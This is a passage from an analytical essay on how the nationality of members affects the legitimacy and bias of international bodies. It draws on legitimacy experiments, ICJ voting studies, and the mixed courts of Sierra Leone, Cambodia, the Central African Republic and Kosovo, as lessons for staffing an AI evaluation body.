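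Han and Li attribute the result to rivalry between superpowers. They reason that people who know little about an international body judge it by its leader's nationality, and so suspect that a leader from a rival country will serve that country. In April 2021 they repeated the experiment with 659 Americans and found a drop of the same size. They also ran a British version with 667 people, in which Britain lost the case, and found that having a Chinese president made no difference, even though British opinion of China had also become very unfavourable. This is fairly good evidence that the American reaction involved more than a general dislike of China.

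Most Americans in the first study still considered the court legitimate after it ruled against their country. The Chinese president mainly affected people whose support was weak, moving them from "somewhat agree" to "somewhat disagree" on one or two of the four statements.

The experiment had no American president, so it did not test whether a compatriot can increase a body's acceptance. It showed that a national of a rival country can reduce acceptance, but that 7.4-point loss does not imply an equal gain from a compatriot. Han and Li also caution that a judge who breaks a tie against one's own country will sway opinion more easily than a foreigner who sits on an organisation's board.

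Steinberg and McDowell (2024), in *Race, Representation, and the Legitimacy of International Organizations*, come closer to testing whether resemblance helps. They ran ten experiments in the United States, South Africa and Kenya to find out whether Black people have more confidence in international organisations with Black leaders. Nearly all such leaders are African, so respondents might be reacting to the leader's continent instead of their race. Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, the head of the World Trade Organization (WTO), is a citizen of both Nigeria and the United States, so the researchers could separate the effects of race and continent by truthfully describing her as "American", "a Black American" or "a Black African".

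Black respondents' confidence in the WTO, on a scale from 0 to 10, was about 0.6 points higher in South Africa and 0.7 points higher in the United States when its head was described as "a Black American" rather than "American". For white respondents, the differences were 0.13 points in South Africa and 0.34 in the United States. Describing her as African instead of American made little further difference to any of these groups. Among Black Americans, the effect was even larger for the head of the International Labour Organization (ILO), a citizen of Togo and Canada. Their confidence was more than a point higher when he was described as a Black man from Canada than when he was described only as Canadian.

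These are averages over everyone in each group, including people who skimmed the text or already knew the leader's race. Steinberg and McDowell estimate that, among people for whom the description changed their beliefs about Okonjo-Iweala's race, confidence rose by 1.2 points in Black South Africans and 3.0 points in Black Americans. The effects were smaller in Kenya, where race is less politically divisive.

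These experiments support part of Hobbs's argument, since people seem to have more confidence in an institution when its leader resembles them in a way they care about. But the resemblance that mattered in these experiments was race. Black Americans responded well to a Canadian, and Black South Africans gained little confidence from learning that the WTO's leader was African. An Australian Aboriginal person might identify more with a Māori expert from New Zealand than with a white Australian one, in which case a seat for "an Australian" could fail to serve its purpose.

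The effect was also larger for the ILO, which few respondents knew much about, than for the better-known WTO or the World Health Organization. A little-known AI evaluation body might therefore gain or lose more from its choice of leader than a famous one. Any advantage would probably shrink as people learned more about the body. Steinberg and McDowell note that having a Black president did not protect the ICC from accusations of racial bias in its choice of defendants.

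Both studies concern the person at the top, who is much more visible than an evaluation body's staff. An experiment by Chow and Han, which Steinberg and McDowell discuss, comes closest to testing an investigation team. Americans thought better of the decisions of a UN-sponsored panel investigating US refugee policy when its members were racially diverse than when all of them were white. This is encouraging for mixed panels, but the experiment again varied race (and gender) and did not compare panels with and without American members.

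There is even less evidence about ordinary employees. Fanny Badache, who interviewed staff at the UN Secretariat, writes that researchers do not know exactly how a representative staff makes an international organisation more legitimate in practice, although people often assume that it does. She proposes that the effect depends partly on what elites believe about geographical representation and partly on how the organisation presents itself. If she is right, hiring Australians would do little for an AI body's standing in Australia unless somebody there noticed and thought it important.

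### Other reasons for trust

Nationality is one of many influences on whether the public accepts an international body. *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, which describes a survey experiment in four countries, finds that an organisation's procedures and its performance each affect popular acceptance. An AI body could therefore gain trust by publishing its methods or by correctly identifying a dangerous model, whatever its members' nationalities.

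Attitudes to international bodies also vary with people's politics. Han and Li cite survey research in which Democrats were nearly twice as likely as Republicans to expect a fair judgment from the ICJ in a case about the United States. In the WTO experiment, party allegiance predicted confidence better than any other respondent characteristic in both South Africa and the United States. Rules on a body's composition will not change some of these attitudes. A chapter of *Legitimacy Politics* (2023), a book on public opinion about global governance, shows that people can also respond differently to the same fact about an organisation. Telling people that an international body had authority reduced acceptance less among those with an internationalist outlook in the United States, but not in Germany.

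Public views of the organisation also depend on who talks about it. Dellmuth and Tallberg (2020), in *Elite communication and the popular legitimacy of international organizations*, tested this with almost 10,000 residents of three countries, using five real organisations. *Legitimacy Politics* presents an experiment on the same question in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Messages from member governments and non-governmental organisations changed citizens' views more than messages from the international organisations themselves, apparently because people found them more credible.

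Suppose an international body investigated the Medicare breach and cleared Services Australia of blame. The Australian prime minister's welcoming the report might do more for public acceptance than having an Australian among the investigators, and if he called it a whitewash, an Australian's signature probably wouldn't be enough to persuade the public. A domestic member could plausibly still help by making it harder for the government to dismiss the report as foreign, but none of these experiments tested this.

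### Do judges vote for their own states?

The evidence of bias is more direct in one respect, because researchers can study what judges did instead of asking people about hypothetical situations. The ICJ is a natural place to look because its judges come from around the world and sometimes hear cases that involve their own countries.

Posner and de Figueiredo (2005), in *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?*, analysed the court's decisions since 1946, which covered only dozens of cases. They found strong evidence that judges favour the states that appoint them and states about as wealthy as their own, and weaker evidence that judges favour states with a similar political system or culture.

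In *An Empirical Study of the Voting Pattern of Judges*, Ma and Guo studied the ICJ's cases from 2005 to 2016 and also found strong evidence that judges favour their home or appointing states. This makes it less likely that the earlier result was peculiar to the Cold War. They also found that judges favour states that share their own state's majority language.

A judge who votes for their own country may be right on the merits, but a strong case should also persuade the foreign judges, who hear the same arguments. If a country's own judge is consistently more favourable to it than the rest of the court, the merits alone probably don't explain the difference. The judge may know the country's law or circumstances better than the others, which would be an argument for including nationals, but it would be odd if better knowledge nearly always helped the home side.

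The small number of cases is a more serious problem. States rarely sue each other, and few appear before the court often enough to measure how their own judges treat them. The studies are therefore better evidence about judges in general than about, for example, a Canadian judge in a Canadian case. In addition, a state with no national on the bench may appoint a judge for the case. It is unlikely to choose someone it expects to vote against it, so some of the measured bias may result from this unusual arrangement.

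Bias can also appear when a judge's own country is not involved. Dyevre (2025), in *Decision Making on the World Court*, used the ICJ's non-unanimous votes up to January 2023 to place the judges on a scale, with those who tended to vote together close to each other. The judges divided along similar lines to their home countries, whose positions earlier researchers had estimated from votes in the UN General Assembly.

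This doesn't show that anybody gave the judges instructions. Dyevre looked only at cases in which the judges disagreed, so his results don't establish how much of the court's work these divisions affect. Joan Donoghue, an American who became the court's president, once said that nationality shapes judges' thinking through their schooling and legal training. Governments may also nominate people whose outlook they already share. Knowing that no member of an AI panel takes orders therefore doesn't fully settle concerns about its independence, because a member can share a government's view of acceptable risk without ever speaking to an official.

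The evidence from the European Court of Human Rights is somewhat more hopeful. Erik Voeten, who studied dissents there in 2008, found no evidence that judges systematically voted along cultural or geopolitical lines. He did find some evidence that judges with insecure careers were more likely to favour their own government when it was a party to the case. But judges from formerly socialist countries were more likely to find violations by their own governments, which suggests that they wanted to correct a particular kind of injustice. A domestic member can thus be harder on the home country than a foreigner would be. For example, an Australian privacy expert who had warned for years about government databases might be a tougher critic of Services Australia than anyone from abroad.

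Voeten's result on careers may be the most relevant to seconded staff. If judges with insecure careers favour the governments that can help them, officials whose government still employs them might do the same. Long contracts that bar a return to government service might reduce this problem without excluding anyone because of their nationality.

### National favouritism among officials

Evidence about judges only partly applies to the people who would run an AI body. Kai Gehring and Stephan Schneider (2018) studied the European commissioner for agriculture, who was responsible for the largest fund in the EU's budget. Commissioners are supposed to serve the EU as a whole, but Gehring and Schneider found that a country's share of the overall budget rose by about one percentage point, or €850 million a year, while one of its nationals held the post.

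That is a large effect, but the commissioner had considerable influence over where a large sum in farm subsidies went. An AI evaluator has no such money to distribute. The nearest equivalents would be choices about which models to test, which incidents to investigate and how severely to word a conclusion. Favouritism in those choices is much harder to notice, because nobody knows what the right distribution would have been.

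Governments behave as though the nationality of officials matters. Han and Li cite figures showing that in April 2020 the UN's senior leaders included 26 Americans and 3 Chinese nationals, in addition to the Chinese heads of four specialised agencies. An American ambassador to the UN later promised to resist China's efforts to fill more key UN posts. Governments may pursue such posts for prestige, but they would probably care less about them if they believed that nationality had no effect on how international officials act.

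UN employees see a trade-off. In July 2019, 306 staff from twenty UN bodies answered a survey about colleagues in regional and local offices. They thought that international staff were better at staying impartial between local groups, while national staff were better at fitting the work to local circumstances, dealing with local people and winning the host country's trust. The respondents were a small, self-selected group rating people like themselves. Still, they describe the two sides of the dispute about domestic staff much as the scholars do.

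### Weighing acceptance against bias

The gain in acceptance cannot be weighed directly against the bias, because the two sets of studies cover different people. The experiments on acceptance mostly concern a director or a president, whose identity the public can easily learn, while the research on bias mostly concerns the votes of ordinary members. These studies therefore do not show how much extra trust a typical domestic member brings, or how biased a typical employee would be.

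It is reasonable to believe that visible leaders have a modest effect on public acceptance and that members tend to favour their own state when it is a party to the case. The ICJ findings make it hard to maintain that nationality makes no difference to professionals. Opinion in Kosovo in 2008 is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the public will reject a body with none of its own nationals on it.

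Hobbs proposes choosing foreign members from similar countries, but the similarities that help an outsider understand the affected country may also make them sympathetic to it. A New Zealander investigating the Medicare breach would share Australia's language and much of its approach to government. The ICJ evidence on language and wealth suggests that this person would be somewhat kinder to Australia than a Brazilian would be. Their understanding of the system may be worth some loss of neutrality.

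How much a bias matters also depends on the voting rule. On a bench of fifteen, one judge who always votes for their own country changes the result only when the other fourteen are evenly split. Under the UN AI panel's consensus rule, a few members who are reluctant to embarrass their own country could have more influence, and no vote would reveal it to readers. Colleagues can't outvote the staff member who writes a first draft, so they would have to check the draft itself.

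When foreign members outnumber domestic ones, any bias among the domestic members is less dangerous, but those members may also be less useful for winning public acceptance. If one of a panel's forty members is Australian, few Australians will know. If that person instead chairs an inquiry into an Australian breach, the Australian public will notice, but other countries will have good reason to wonder whether the inquiry was too lenient on the Australian government.

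The effect on acceptance may also differ between countries. An American chair might reassure Americans that a report on OpenAI was fair but make Australians suspect it was lenient. A Chinese chair might reduce support for the same report in the United States without changing opinion in Britain. When an AI system affects dozens of countries, there may be no chair who reassures all of them.

Recusal would let a body include people of every nationality while keeping them off cases that involve their own country. But it would not remove the broader alignment that Dyevre found between judges and their home states. It would also exclude the domestic member from the cases where the public at home is most likely to care who takes part.

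## How mixed criminal courts divide seats and votes

A mixed criminal court needs rules on how many judges come from the country concerned, who appoints them, and what happens when they disagree with their foreign colleagues. The founders of the courts for Sierra Leone, Cambodia and the Central African Republic chose quite different rules. Cambodia's rules were tested the most, because the court's local and foreign officials disagreed for more than a decade about the same few suspects.

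### Why the UN turned to mixed courts

By the late 1990s, governments were tired of paying for the slow, expensive tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda. The permanent International Criminal Court did not yet exist. Many diplomats thought that countries should try their own war criminals, but a country just out of a civil war might have few judges left, or judges nobody trusted. A bench of local and foreign judges looked like a cheaper way to hold credible trials near the victims. Governments and the UN created six such courts between 2000 and 2007.

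The founders hoped that fair representation would bring public acceptance, and that local judges would learn international criminal law by working beside people who already practised it.

The number of seats on each side depended at least as much on bargaining. Sierra Leone's president had asked for a court. In August 2000 the Security Council told the Secretary-General to negotiate one with Sierra Leone's government, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the establishment of a Special Court* (2000). In Cambodia, a group of UN experts first proposed a tribunal with only foreign judges, but Hun Sen, the prime minister, wanted a national court with some foreign help. The UN doubted that Cambodian judges would be independent of him, and the two sides took years to reach a compromise.

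| Court | Chamber | Seats for the national side | Seats for the international side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | Each trial chamber | 1 | 2 |
| Sierra Leone | Appeals | 2 | 3 |
| Cambodia | Pre-trial | 3 | 2 |
| Cambodia | Trial | 3 | 2 |
| Cambodia | Supreme Court | 4 | 3 |
| Central African Republic | Indictment | 1 | 2 |
| Central African Republic | Each trial section | 2 | 1 |
| Central African Republic | Appeals | 1 | 2 |

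### Sierra Leone gave seats to foreigners

The January 2002 agreement between the UN and Sierra Leone on the Special Court for Sierra Leone let the government appoint one of the three judges in each trial chamber and two of the five appeal judges (United Nations, 2024). The Secretary-General appointed the rest from nominees of states, particularly West African and Commonwealth states. The judges decided by simple majority, so the Secretary-General's appointees could outvote the government's in every chamber.

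The agreement did not require the government's judges to be Sierra Leonean. By 2005, when the second trial chamber was at work, the government had given two of its four seats to foreigners, Geoffrey Robertson, a barrister from London, and Richard Lussick, a judge from Samoa. Only two of the court's eleven judges were Sierra Leonean. The agreement did specify a Sierra Leonean deputy prosecutor, but the first to hold the post was Desmond de Silva, who was British.

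The government may have had few candidates. The Secretary-General had reported that local resources were scarce or non-existent, and that hardly any local lawyers had experience of international criminal law. The government may also have thought that well-known foreigners would make the court look more impartial. Whatever its reasons, it kept its power to appoint judges, but its choices made the bench much less like the public. Similarly, a charter that promises "a seat for Australia" would let the Australian government appoint a foreigner unless it specified that the seat was for an Australian.

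As a result, the court's most famous trial had no Sierra Leonean among its three trial judges, who came from Samoa, Northern Ireland and Uganda. The defendant was Charles Taylor, the former president of Liberia, who was accused of helping the rebels in Sierra Leone's civil war. The agreement allowed the court to move abroad if circumstances required, and the judges heard the case in the Netherlands for fear of unrest.

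Bankole Thompson, a Sierra Leonean, was one of the three judges who tried two leaders of the Civil Defence Forces, a militia that had fought for Sierra Leone's elected government and that many people in the country regarded as heroes. In 2007 the two foreign judges convicted both men of war crimes. Thompson voted to acquit them, largely because they had been fighting to restore a democratic government. The appeal judges upheld convictions against both men and lengthened their sentences.

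Thompson's dissent may reflect the home bias that researchers have measured at the International Court of Justice, or he may have understood better than his colleagues what the alternative to the militia had been. A single case can't settle which. With one seat out of three, he could not change the verdict, but he could publish his reasons, and Sierra Leoneans who disliked the outcome could see that a judge had taken their side seriously.

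The government and its foreign partners shared other powers too. The Secretary-General appointed the chief prosecutor after consulting the government. He had recommended a foreigner so that the office would look independent. The states that contributed most of the money had no judges of their own on the court, but they sat on a management committee with the government and the Secretary-General. The committee gave policy direction on all non-judicial matters, including efficiency.

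### Cambodia's supermajority rule

Cambodia and the UN agreed in 2003 that Cambodians would hold a majority in every chamber of the Khmer Rouge court. In exchange, decisions would require more than a simple majority. The judges had to try for unanimity, and if they failed, a decision needed four votes in the five-member Pre-Trial and Trial Chambers and five in the seven-member Supreme Court Chamber.

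To convict anyone, the three Cambodian judges in the Trial Chamber therefore needed one foreign vote, and the two foreign judges needed two Cambodian votes. The same was true in the Supreme Court Chamber, which had four Cambodian judges and three foreign ones.

The rule gave both the Cambodian and the foreign judges a veto, though people often describe it as a foreign veto. In a chamber of five, any two judges could block a decision, so two of the three Cambodians could do it even if the third disagreed. In the Supreme Court Chamber, blocking took three votes, so the three foreign judges could do it together, as could any three of the four Cambodians.

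In the court's first case, the final sentence received only the minimum number of votes it needed. Kaing Guek Eav, known as Duch, had run a prison from which the Khmer Rouge sent at least 12,000 people to their deaths. In 2010 the Trial Chamber sentenced him to 35 years, then reduced the term to compensate for his illegal detention before the court existed. In 2012 the Supreme Court Chamber raised the sentence to life. Two of its three foreign judges dissented because they thought he should still get some reduction for the illegal detention. The four Cambodian judges and the remaining foreign judge cast the five votes the rule required.

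A supermajority rule also needs a default for when neither side has enough votes, and Cambodia's had a different default at each stage. If fewer than four trial judges voted to convict, the court had to acquit. The court also had two chief prosecutors and two investigating judges, with one Cambodian and one foreigner in each pair. If either pair disagreed before trial about whether to go ahead, they could take the dispute to the Pre-Trial Chamber. The investigation or prosecution would then proceed unless four of the chamber's five judges voted to stop it.

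On paper, this was a strong protection against political interference. If the Cambodian government wanted to stop a case and all three Cambodian judges agreed, they would still need the vote of at least one foreign judge.

### Cases 003 and 004

In 2008 the foreign co-prosecutor, Robert Petit of Canada, wanted the court to investigate five more former Khmer Rouge officials, who became the suspects in Cases 003 and 004. His Cambodian counterpart, Chea Leang, objected. She argued that more prosecutions could threaten the country's stability, that the court had limited time and money, and that its founders had intended only a small number of trials.

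The dispute went to the Pre-Trial Chamber. In August 2009 the three Cambodian judges sided with Chea Leang and the two foreign judges with Petit. Neither side had the four votes needed for a decision, so the investigations went ahead, as the agreement provided.

In October 2010 Prime Minister Hun Sen told the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, that Cambodia would not allow Case 003 to go to trial. In April 2011 the investigating judges, You Bunleng of Cambodia and Siegfried Blunk of Germany, announced that they had finished investigating it, although they had not questioned the suspects. Blunk resigned that October, citing public statements by Cambodian ministers against the cases. Cambodia refused to appoint his designated replacement, Laurent Kasper-Ansermet of Switzerland. He started work anyway, but left in 2012 after You Bunleng refused to recognise his decisions as valid.

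Foreign judges who served later reopened the investigations and spent years on them. One suspect, Sou Met, died in 2013. The cases against the other four ended as follows.

| Suspect | What the two investigating judges decided | How the case ended |
|---|---|---|
| Im Chaem | Both dismissed the case, 2017 | The Pre-Trial Chamber split in 2018, and the dismissal stood |
| Ao An | The Cambodian dismissed it and the foreigner indicted him, 2018 | The Supreme Court Chamber ended the case in August 2020 |
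| Meas Muth | The Cambodian dismissed it and the foreigner indicted him, 2018 | The Supreme Court Chamber ended the case in December 2021 |
| Yim Tith | The Cambodian dismissed it and the foreigner indicted him, 2019 | The Supreme Court Chamber ended the case in December 2021 |

In the last three cases, the two investigating judges issued conflicting orders, one dismissing the case and one indicting the suspect, instead of first sending their disagreement to the Pre-Trial Chamber. If the chamber lacked four votes on an appeal, a dismissal stood and an indictment went to trial. The chamber's Cambodian and foreign judges divided again, which exposed a gap in the rules, because each suspect's case was both dismissed and sent to trial by default.

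All five members of the Pre-Trial Chamber agreed that the two investigating judges had acted unlawfully in issuing opposite orders, but disagreed on what should happen next. Because there was no valid indictment, the Supreme Court Chamber ended the cases before any of the suspects went to trial.

The supermajority rule had prevented the Cambodian judges from formally stopping the investigations, but it didn't require anyone to cooperate with the investigators. A Cambodian official in a shared office could withhold a signature, refuse to recognise a colleague or issue a contrary order. Earlier, in the main case against the surviving Khmer Rouge leaders, the foreign investigating judge had summoned six senior government figures as witnesses in 2009. You Bunleng, the Cambodian investigating judge, did not sign the summonses, and none of the six appeared.

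Cambodian judges who voted against a prosecution may not always have been obeying Hun Sen, because they also had legal grounds for their votes. The court could try only senior leaders and those "most responsible" for the crimes, and people could honestly disagree about whether these suspects qualified. In Im Chaem's case, the foreign investigating judge agreed with his Cambodian colleague that she did not.

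But the pattern is hard to explain by legal judgement alone. The prime minister had announced the result he wanted, and the Cambodian members of the Pre-Trial Chamber kept voting together for decisions that would produce it. Cambodian officials at the court also depended on the state for their careers. You Bunleng became president of Cambodia's Court of Appeal in 2007, while working at the mixed court, and Chea Leang became the Supreme Court's chief prosecutor in 2009. Ney Thol, one of the Cambodians in the Pre-Trial Chamber, was an army general who headed the military court. A government hardly needs to instruct people in such positions. They resembled seconded staff, although they held voting seats.

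### A national court in the Central African Republic

The newest of the three courts is part of the Central African Republic's own judicial system. The transitional parliament created it in 2015 through *Loi organique n° 15-003*, and it opened in Bangui, the capital, in 2018. The law provides for 11 national judges and 10 international ones. The UN peacekeeping mission proposes the international judges, and a national authority appoints them.

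The law has no equivalent of Cambodia's supermajority, so the two Central African judges in a trial section can outvote the one foreign judge. Foreign judges have the majority in the Appeals Chamber, where two of them can outvote the Central African judge who presides. Because that chamber reconsiders both the facts and the law and can change a verdict itself, the foreign judges can decide the final verdict if they agree.

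The same principle governs disagreements between investigating judges. One national and one foreign judge run each investigation together, and both must sign every important decision. If they disagree, they submit their differences in writing to the indictment chamber, which has two foreign judges and one national. The chamber must rule within five days, and its decision binds both judges. If Cambodia had had a chamber that could settle such disputes by simple majority, two opposite orders would have been much less likely to stand for years.

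The drafters gave the most visible posts to Central Africans. The court's president and the presiding judge of each chamber must be Central African, even in chambers where foreigners hold the majority. The chief prosecutor is a foreigner with a national deputy. If there is an odd number of assistant prosecutors, the extra one must be international. This seems a sensible way to have nationals represent the court in public while foreigners control sensitive decisions, though it may also lead people to overestimate the presiding judge's power.

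The investigators are a weaker point. All of the court's own police officers are on loan from the Central African police and gendarmerie, and the suspects may include their colleagues from those forces. The officers work under the special prosecutor, and the law allows the UN mission to provide police to help them. The foreign majority in the indictment chamber can rule on the evidence the officers bring, but it is less able to notice evidence they fail to collect.

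The law also contradicts itself about how many judges should hear a trial, since one article describes trial sections of three and another says that a bench has seven. In practice, three judges have heard trials. The Cour pénale spéciale (2025), as the court is known in French, listed Aimé-Pascal Delimo, Emile Ndjapou and Herizo Rado Andriamanantena as the judges who gave a verdict in June 2025. The same three heard a trial in 2026 about massacres around the town of Guen. Justice Info's *Special Criminal Court* describes them as the court's only trial section, although the law had provided for three sections.

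### The Central African court's record and its money

The court gave its first verdict in 2022. It has since convicted 19 people of war crimes and crimes against humanity in four cases, according to Amnesty International's *Central African Republic*, which drew on 63 interviews during a visit to Bangui in April 2026. The judges expect to give their verdict in the Guen case in December. The ICC also wanted one of the defendants in that case, Edmond Beina. The 2015 law requires the national court to give way when the ICC's prosecutor takes up the same case, but Africanews' *ICC convicts former CAR militia commander of crimes against humanity* (2026) reported that the court resisted his transfer to The Hague.

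The court's most senior defendant is François Bozizé, the country's president from 2003 to 2013. He went on trial in June 2026 over abuses by his security forces at a prison and a military training centre. The judges are trying him in his absence because he lives in Guinea-Bissau, which has refused to hand him over, according to the Associated Press' *UN-backed court opens trial of former Central African Republic president Bozizé* (2026). Foreign staff and UN support have apparently helped the court charge a former head of state, but it still has no power to arrest him.

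Funding has become the more urgent problem. The court relies entirely on voluntary contributions, and in 2025 the United States, its second-largest donor, withdrew. The court dismissed a quarter of its staff that August and September, and foreign experts were especially affected. According to Amnesty International's *CAR* (2026), the court went from four teams of investigators to one, with 15 investigations open. It also lost more than half of its witness-protection staff. Amnesty reported that by October 2026 the prosecutor could no longer open new investigations, and only the UN and the European Union were still contributing. The court's mandate ends in October 2028.

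The composition rules make this worse because every decision-making bench must by law include at least one international member. If donors stop paying for foreign judges, the national judges cannot lawfully continue alone, even if they are capable of finishing the case. Any guaranteed seat therefore needs a rule for what happens when it is empty.

### Convictions, costs and public opinion

Critics of the mixed courts first point to their cost. Cambodia's court had spent about $337 million by the end of its last appeal in 2022 and convicted three people, Duch, Nuon Chea and Khieu Samphan, at more than $110 million each. Sierra Leone's court spent roughly $300 million and convicted nine people, including Taylor, at about $33 million each. The founders had expected mixed courts to be quicker and cheaper than the earlier tribunals, but they were largely wrong.

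Cost per conviction is a crude measure, because acquittals and a careful public record of what happened add to the cost but not to the number of convictions. Cambodia's court also spent money on defendants who died or became unfit for trial. Cambodia had not agreed to a tribunal run by foreigners, so the realistic alternatives to the mixed court were a purely national court under Hun Sen's influence or no trials at all.

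The Central African Republic allows a more direct comparison, because the ICC investigated the same conflicts for about 15 years. The ICC has convicted three people of atrocities committed in them. The latest was the rebel commander Mahamat Said Abdel Kani, found guilty of crimes against humanity in September 2026. It acquitted the former Congolese vice-president Jean-Pierre Bemba on appeal and dropped the charges against a former minister. The mixed court has reached 19 convictions, many more than the ICC, but the ICC has mostly pursued more senior people. Amnesty warned in February that, if the mixed court closed then, it would have arrested and tried in person only a few low-level suspects. Bozizé's trial only partly answers this criticism while he remains abroad.

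Critics also say that a mixed court can lend respectability to a government that controls part of it. In Cambodia, the UN's participation gave the trials international standing, while Cambodian officials helped keep Cases 003 and 004 from going to trial. Defenders point out that the foreign judges and prosecutors exposed the obstruction by publishing opposing opinions and indictments, so anyone can read the evidence against the suspects who escaped trial. A purely national court would probably have published no such indictments.

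Opinion surveys show a more favourable view of the courts than the critics hold. Researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, interviewed 1,000 people in December 2010 for the survey that found 83 per cent support in Cambodia. More respondents expected the court to promote reconciliation than in the researchers' 2008 survey. But a quarter knew nothing about the court, even though it had been working for four years. The survey also took place before the investigating judges closed Case 003 in 2011, so it does not measure how Cambodians reacted to the obstruction that followed.

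In a 2012 survey of about 2,800 people in Sierra Leone and Liberia, led by the campaign group No Peace Without Justice, nearly 80 per cent thought the Special Court had accomplished its task. The survey took place shortly after the verdict against Taylor, whose trial judges included no Sierra Leonean. The court also had hearings in Freetown, Sierra Leonean staff and years of public outreach, any of which could have affected opinion more than the nationality of the judges in one trial.

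Neither survey isolates the effect of the domestic judges, but both suggest that the public can tolerate a good deal of foreign control. In the Central African Republic, a victims' representative told Amnesty that they wanted the mixed court to continue because, in the ordinary courts, its cases would be before "our judges, and their superiors will influence them". A court can address influence from superiors without excluding domestic judges.

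### What remained of the training

Training local judges was supposed to be the lasting benefit of mixed courts. The Special Court for Sierra Leone had some individual successes. Sierra Leonean Binta Mansaray became the court's registrar, its chief administrator, in 2010. Joseph Kamara, its former deputy prosecutor, later ran the country's anti-corruption commission and then became attorney general. But these careers did not amount to reform of the justice system, and relations with the ordinary courts were sometimes poor. At one point most of the local judiciary refused to work with the Special Court because they felt patronised by their foreign counterparts.

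Part of the difficulty was that training usually reached local judges but not foreign ones. In East Timor, where the UN ran a mixed court from 2000, the organisers taught local judges international law but did little to teach the foreigners local law. When the Yugoslavia tribunal ran a course in 2000 for judges and prosecutors working in Kosovo, most of the international ones did not attend. In Bosnia's war-crimes chamber, foreign judges lived elsewhere and flew in for one week a month, which made it difficult for them and their Bosnian colleagues to learn much from each other. One Bosnian judge there said that the hardest part of the job was explaining to a foreign judge how people in Bosnia saw things.

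The founders of Cambodia's court had good reason to think legal skill was scarce, because few lawyers had survived the Khmer Rouge. By the time of Cases 003 and 004, the Cambodian judges had learned to run war-crimes cases through years of complicated trials, and some held the highest legal offices in the country. But they still worked for a state whose prime minister had said which cases he would allow, and training could not change that.

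## The Kosovo Specialist Chambers, a court without Kosovar judges

Cambodia's prime minister announced which cases he would allow, but in Kosovo some of the likely defendants were running the country themselves. The founders of the Kosovo Specialist Chambers, which try crimes from the war of 1998–99 and its aftermath, therefore made the court fully internationalised, meaning that it acts on one country's affairs but has none of that country's nationals as judges or staff. Most Kosovo Albanians, the country's majority, consider the court's mandate unfair, but it is much less clear whether they would think better of the court if some of its judges were Kosovar.

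### A Kosovo court in The Hague

The court legally belongs to Kosovo, whose Assembly amended the constitution and passed a law in August 2015 to create it. Kathelijne Schenkel explains the structure in *The Kosovo Specialist Court and Transitional Justice* (2021), a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX. The court has four chambers, one attached to each level of Kosovo's court system, and they take precedence over the country's other courts. A separate Specialist Prosecutor's Office investigates and brings the cases.

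Almost everything else about the court is foreign. The European Union pays for it, the hearings take place in the Netherlands, and the court will close only when the EU gives notice. Its judges and staff must be citizens of an EU member state or one of five other contributing states (Canada, Norway, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States), according to *Delivering Justice at the Specialist Chambers* (Doyle, 2026), an article the court's spokesperson wrote for a Kosovar news site. The 2015 law also provided for a seat in Kosovo, but six years later Schenkel was still urging the court to establish a permanent presence there.

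The court can try crimes that began or took place in Kosovo between January 1998 and December 2000, whichever side of the war committed them. But the prosecutors inherited an investigation into the Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA), the ethnic Albanian guerrilla force that fought Serbian rule, and they have charged only people from that side.

### Why the founders left Kosovars out

The investigation began when Dick Marty, a Swiss politician, reported to the Council of Europe that KLA members had abducted, tortured and killed prisoners. An EU task force followed up his report and announced in 2014 that it had enough evidence to charge senior KLA officials with persecuting Serbs, Roma and Albanian opponents, though not enough to support Marty's allegations of organ trafficking. Many former KLA leaders had gone into politics. Hashim Thaçi, whom Marty had named, was prime minister at the time and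 later became president.

Kosovo had already tried mixing local and foreign personnel. The UN mission that governed the territory after the war identified almost 1,200 possible war crimes, but between 2000 and 2008 prosecutors in its courts charged only 23 people. EU judges and prosecutors then worked inside Kosovo's courts, and their mission charged 52 people by 2018. Threats against witnesses hampered both missions, as well as the Yugoslavia tribunal's investigations.

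Foreigners were partly to blame for this record too. Marty accused the international organisations in Kosovo of sacrificing justice for short-term stability, and several scholars have since suggested that the EU mission was unwilling to pursue powerful politicians. Excluding Kosovars protected the new court from Kosovo's government, but not from the interests of the governments that funded it.

Witnesses faced real danger. *Public perception of the Kosovo Specialist Court* (Warren, Koliqi and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2017 survey for PAX and its partners in which 82.1 per cent of Kosovo Serbs and 48.8 per cent of Kosovo Albanians thought it was unsafe to testify at the court. People in the accompanying discussion groups said Kosovo was so small that defendants would nearly always find out who had testified. One Albanian woman said she would testify only if she could do so abroad.

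Later events justified these fears. In September 2020, leaders of the KLA War Veterans' Association announced that they had received thousands of the court's confidential files, including witnesses' names, and offered the files to journalists. KMUW's *Kosovo's ex-President Thaci convicted of war crimes, sentenced to 25 years* (2026) reported that the court convicted two of the leaders in 2022. In another case, three people pleaded guilty to intimidating a witness. After the leak, several witnesses and their families had to move, according to Justice Info's *Kosovo’s Special Court* (2026). Thaçi and four others also face charges of obstructing justice.

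This is good evidence for holding the trials abroad, but weaker evidence for barring Kosovars from working on them. The files reached the veterans despite the nationality rule, which doesn't stop a foreign employee from copying or losing a file. When Schenkel wrote six months later, it was still unclear how the veterans got them. Most of the files were reportedly letters between the EU task force and Serbia's war-crimes prosecutor, so the leak could have started in any of several offices.

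The stronger argument for foreign judges is the pressure that Kosovar judges would have faced. In 2020 Kosovo's prime minister, Albin Kurti, dismissed an adviser for saying that individual KLA fighters had committed crimes. A Kosovar judge would have had to say the same about a former president in a judgment, and then go home to Kosovo. Even an honest judge might have hesitated, and most would have had relatives there who could be threatened.

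### Pressure to accept the court

In 2014 the EU and the United States formally asked Kosovo to accept a special court. The Assembly agreed by 89 votes to 22. Thaçi supported the agreement, but called the court "the biggest injustice and insult" that anyone could do to Kosovo. The EU made the court a condition of Kosovo's progress towards membership, and foreign governments warned that the UN Security Council would create its own tribunal if Kosovo refused. The constitutional amendment to allow the court still failed its first vote in July 2015 and did not pass until August.

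The pressure continued after the court opened. When a group of Kosovar politicians tried to repeal the law establishing the court in December 2017, the American ambassador said that the United States would regard this as "a stab in the back", and the politicians gave up.

Aidan Hehir, a political scientist at the University of Westminster, argues in *Lessons Learned?* (2019) that a court created in this way lacks local legitimacy. Guido Acquaviva, then the court's deputy registrar, told Hehir that the court's legitimacy came mainly from the two-thirds majority of elected representatives who had established it. That is a reasonable defence of its normative legitimacy, but it doesn't address Hehir's complaint, which is about sociological legitimacy.

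### What the surveys asked

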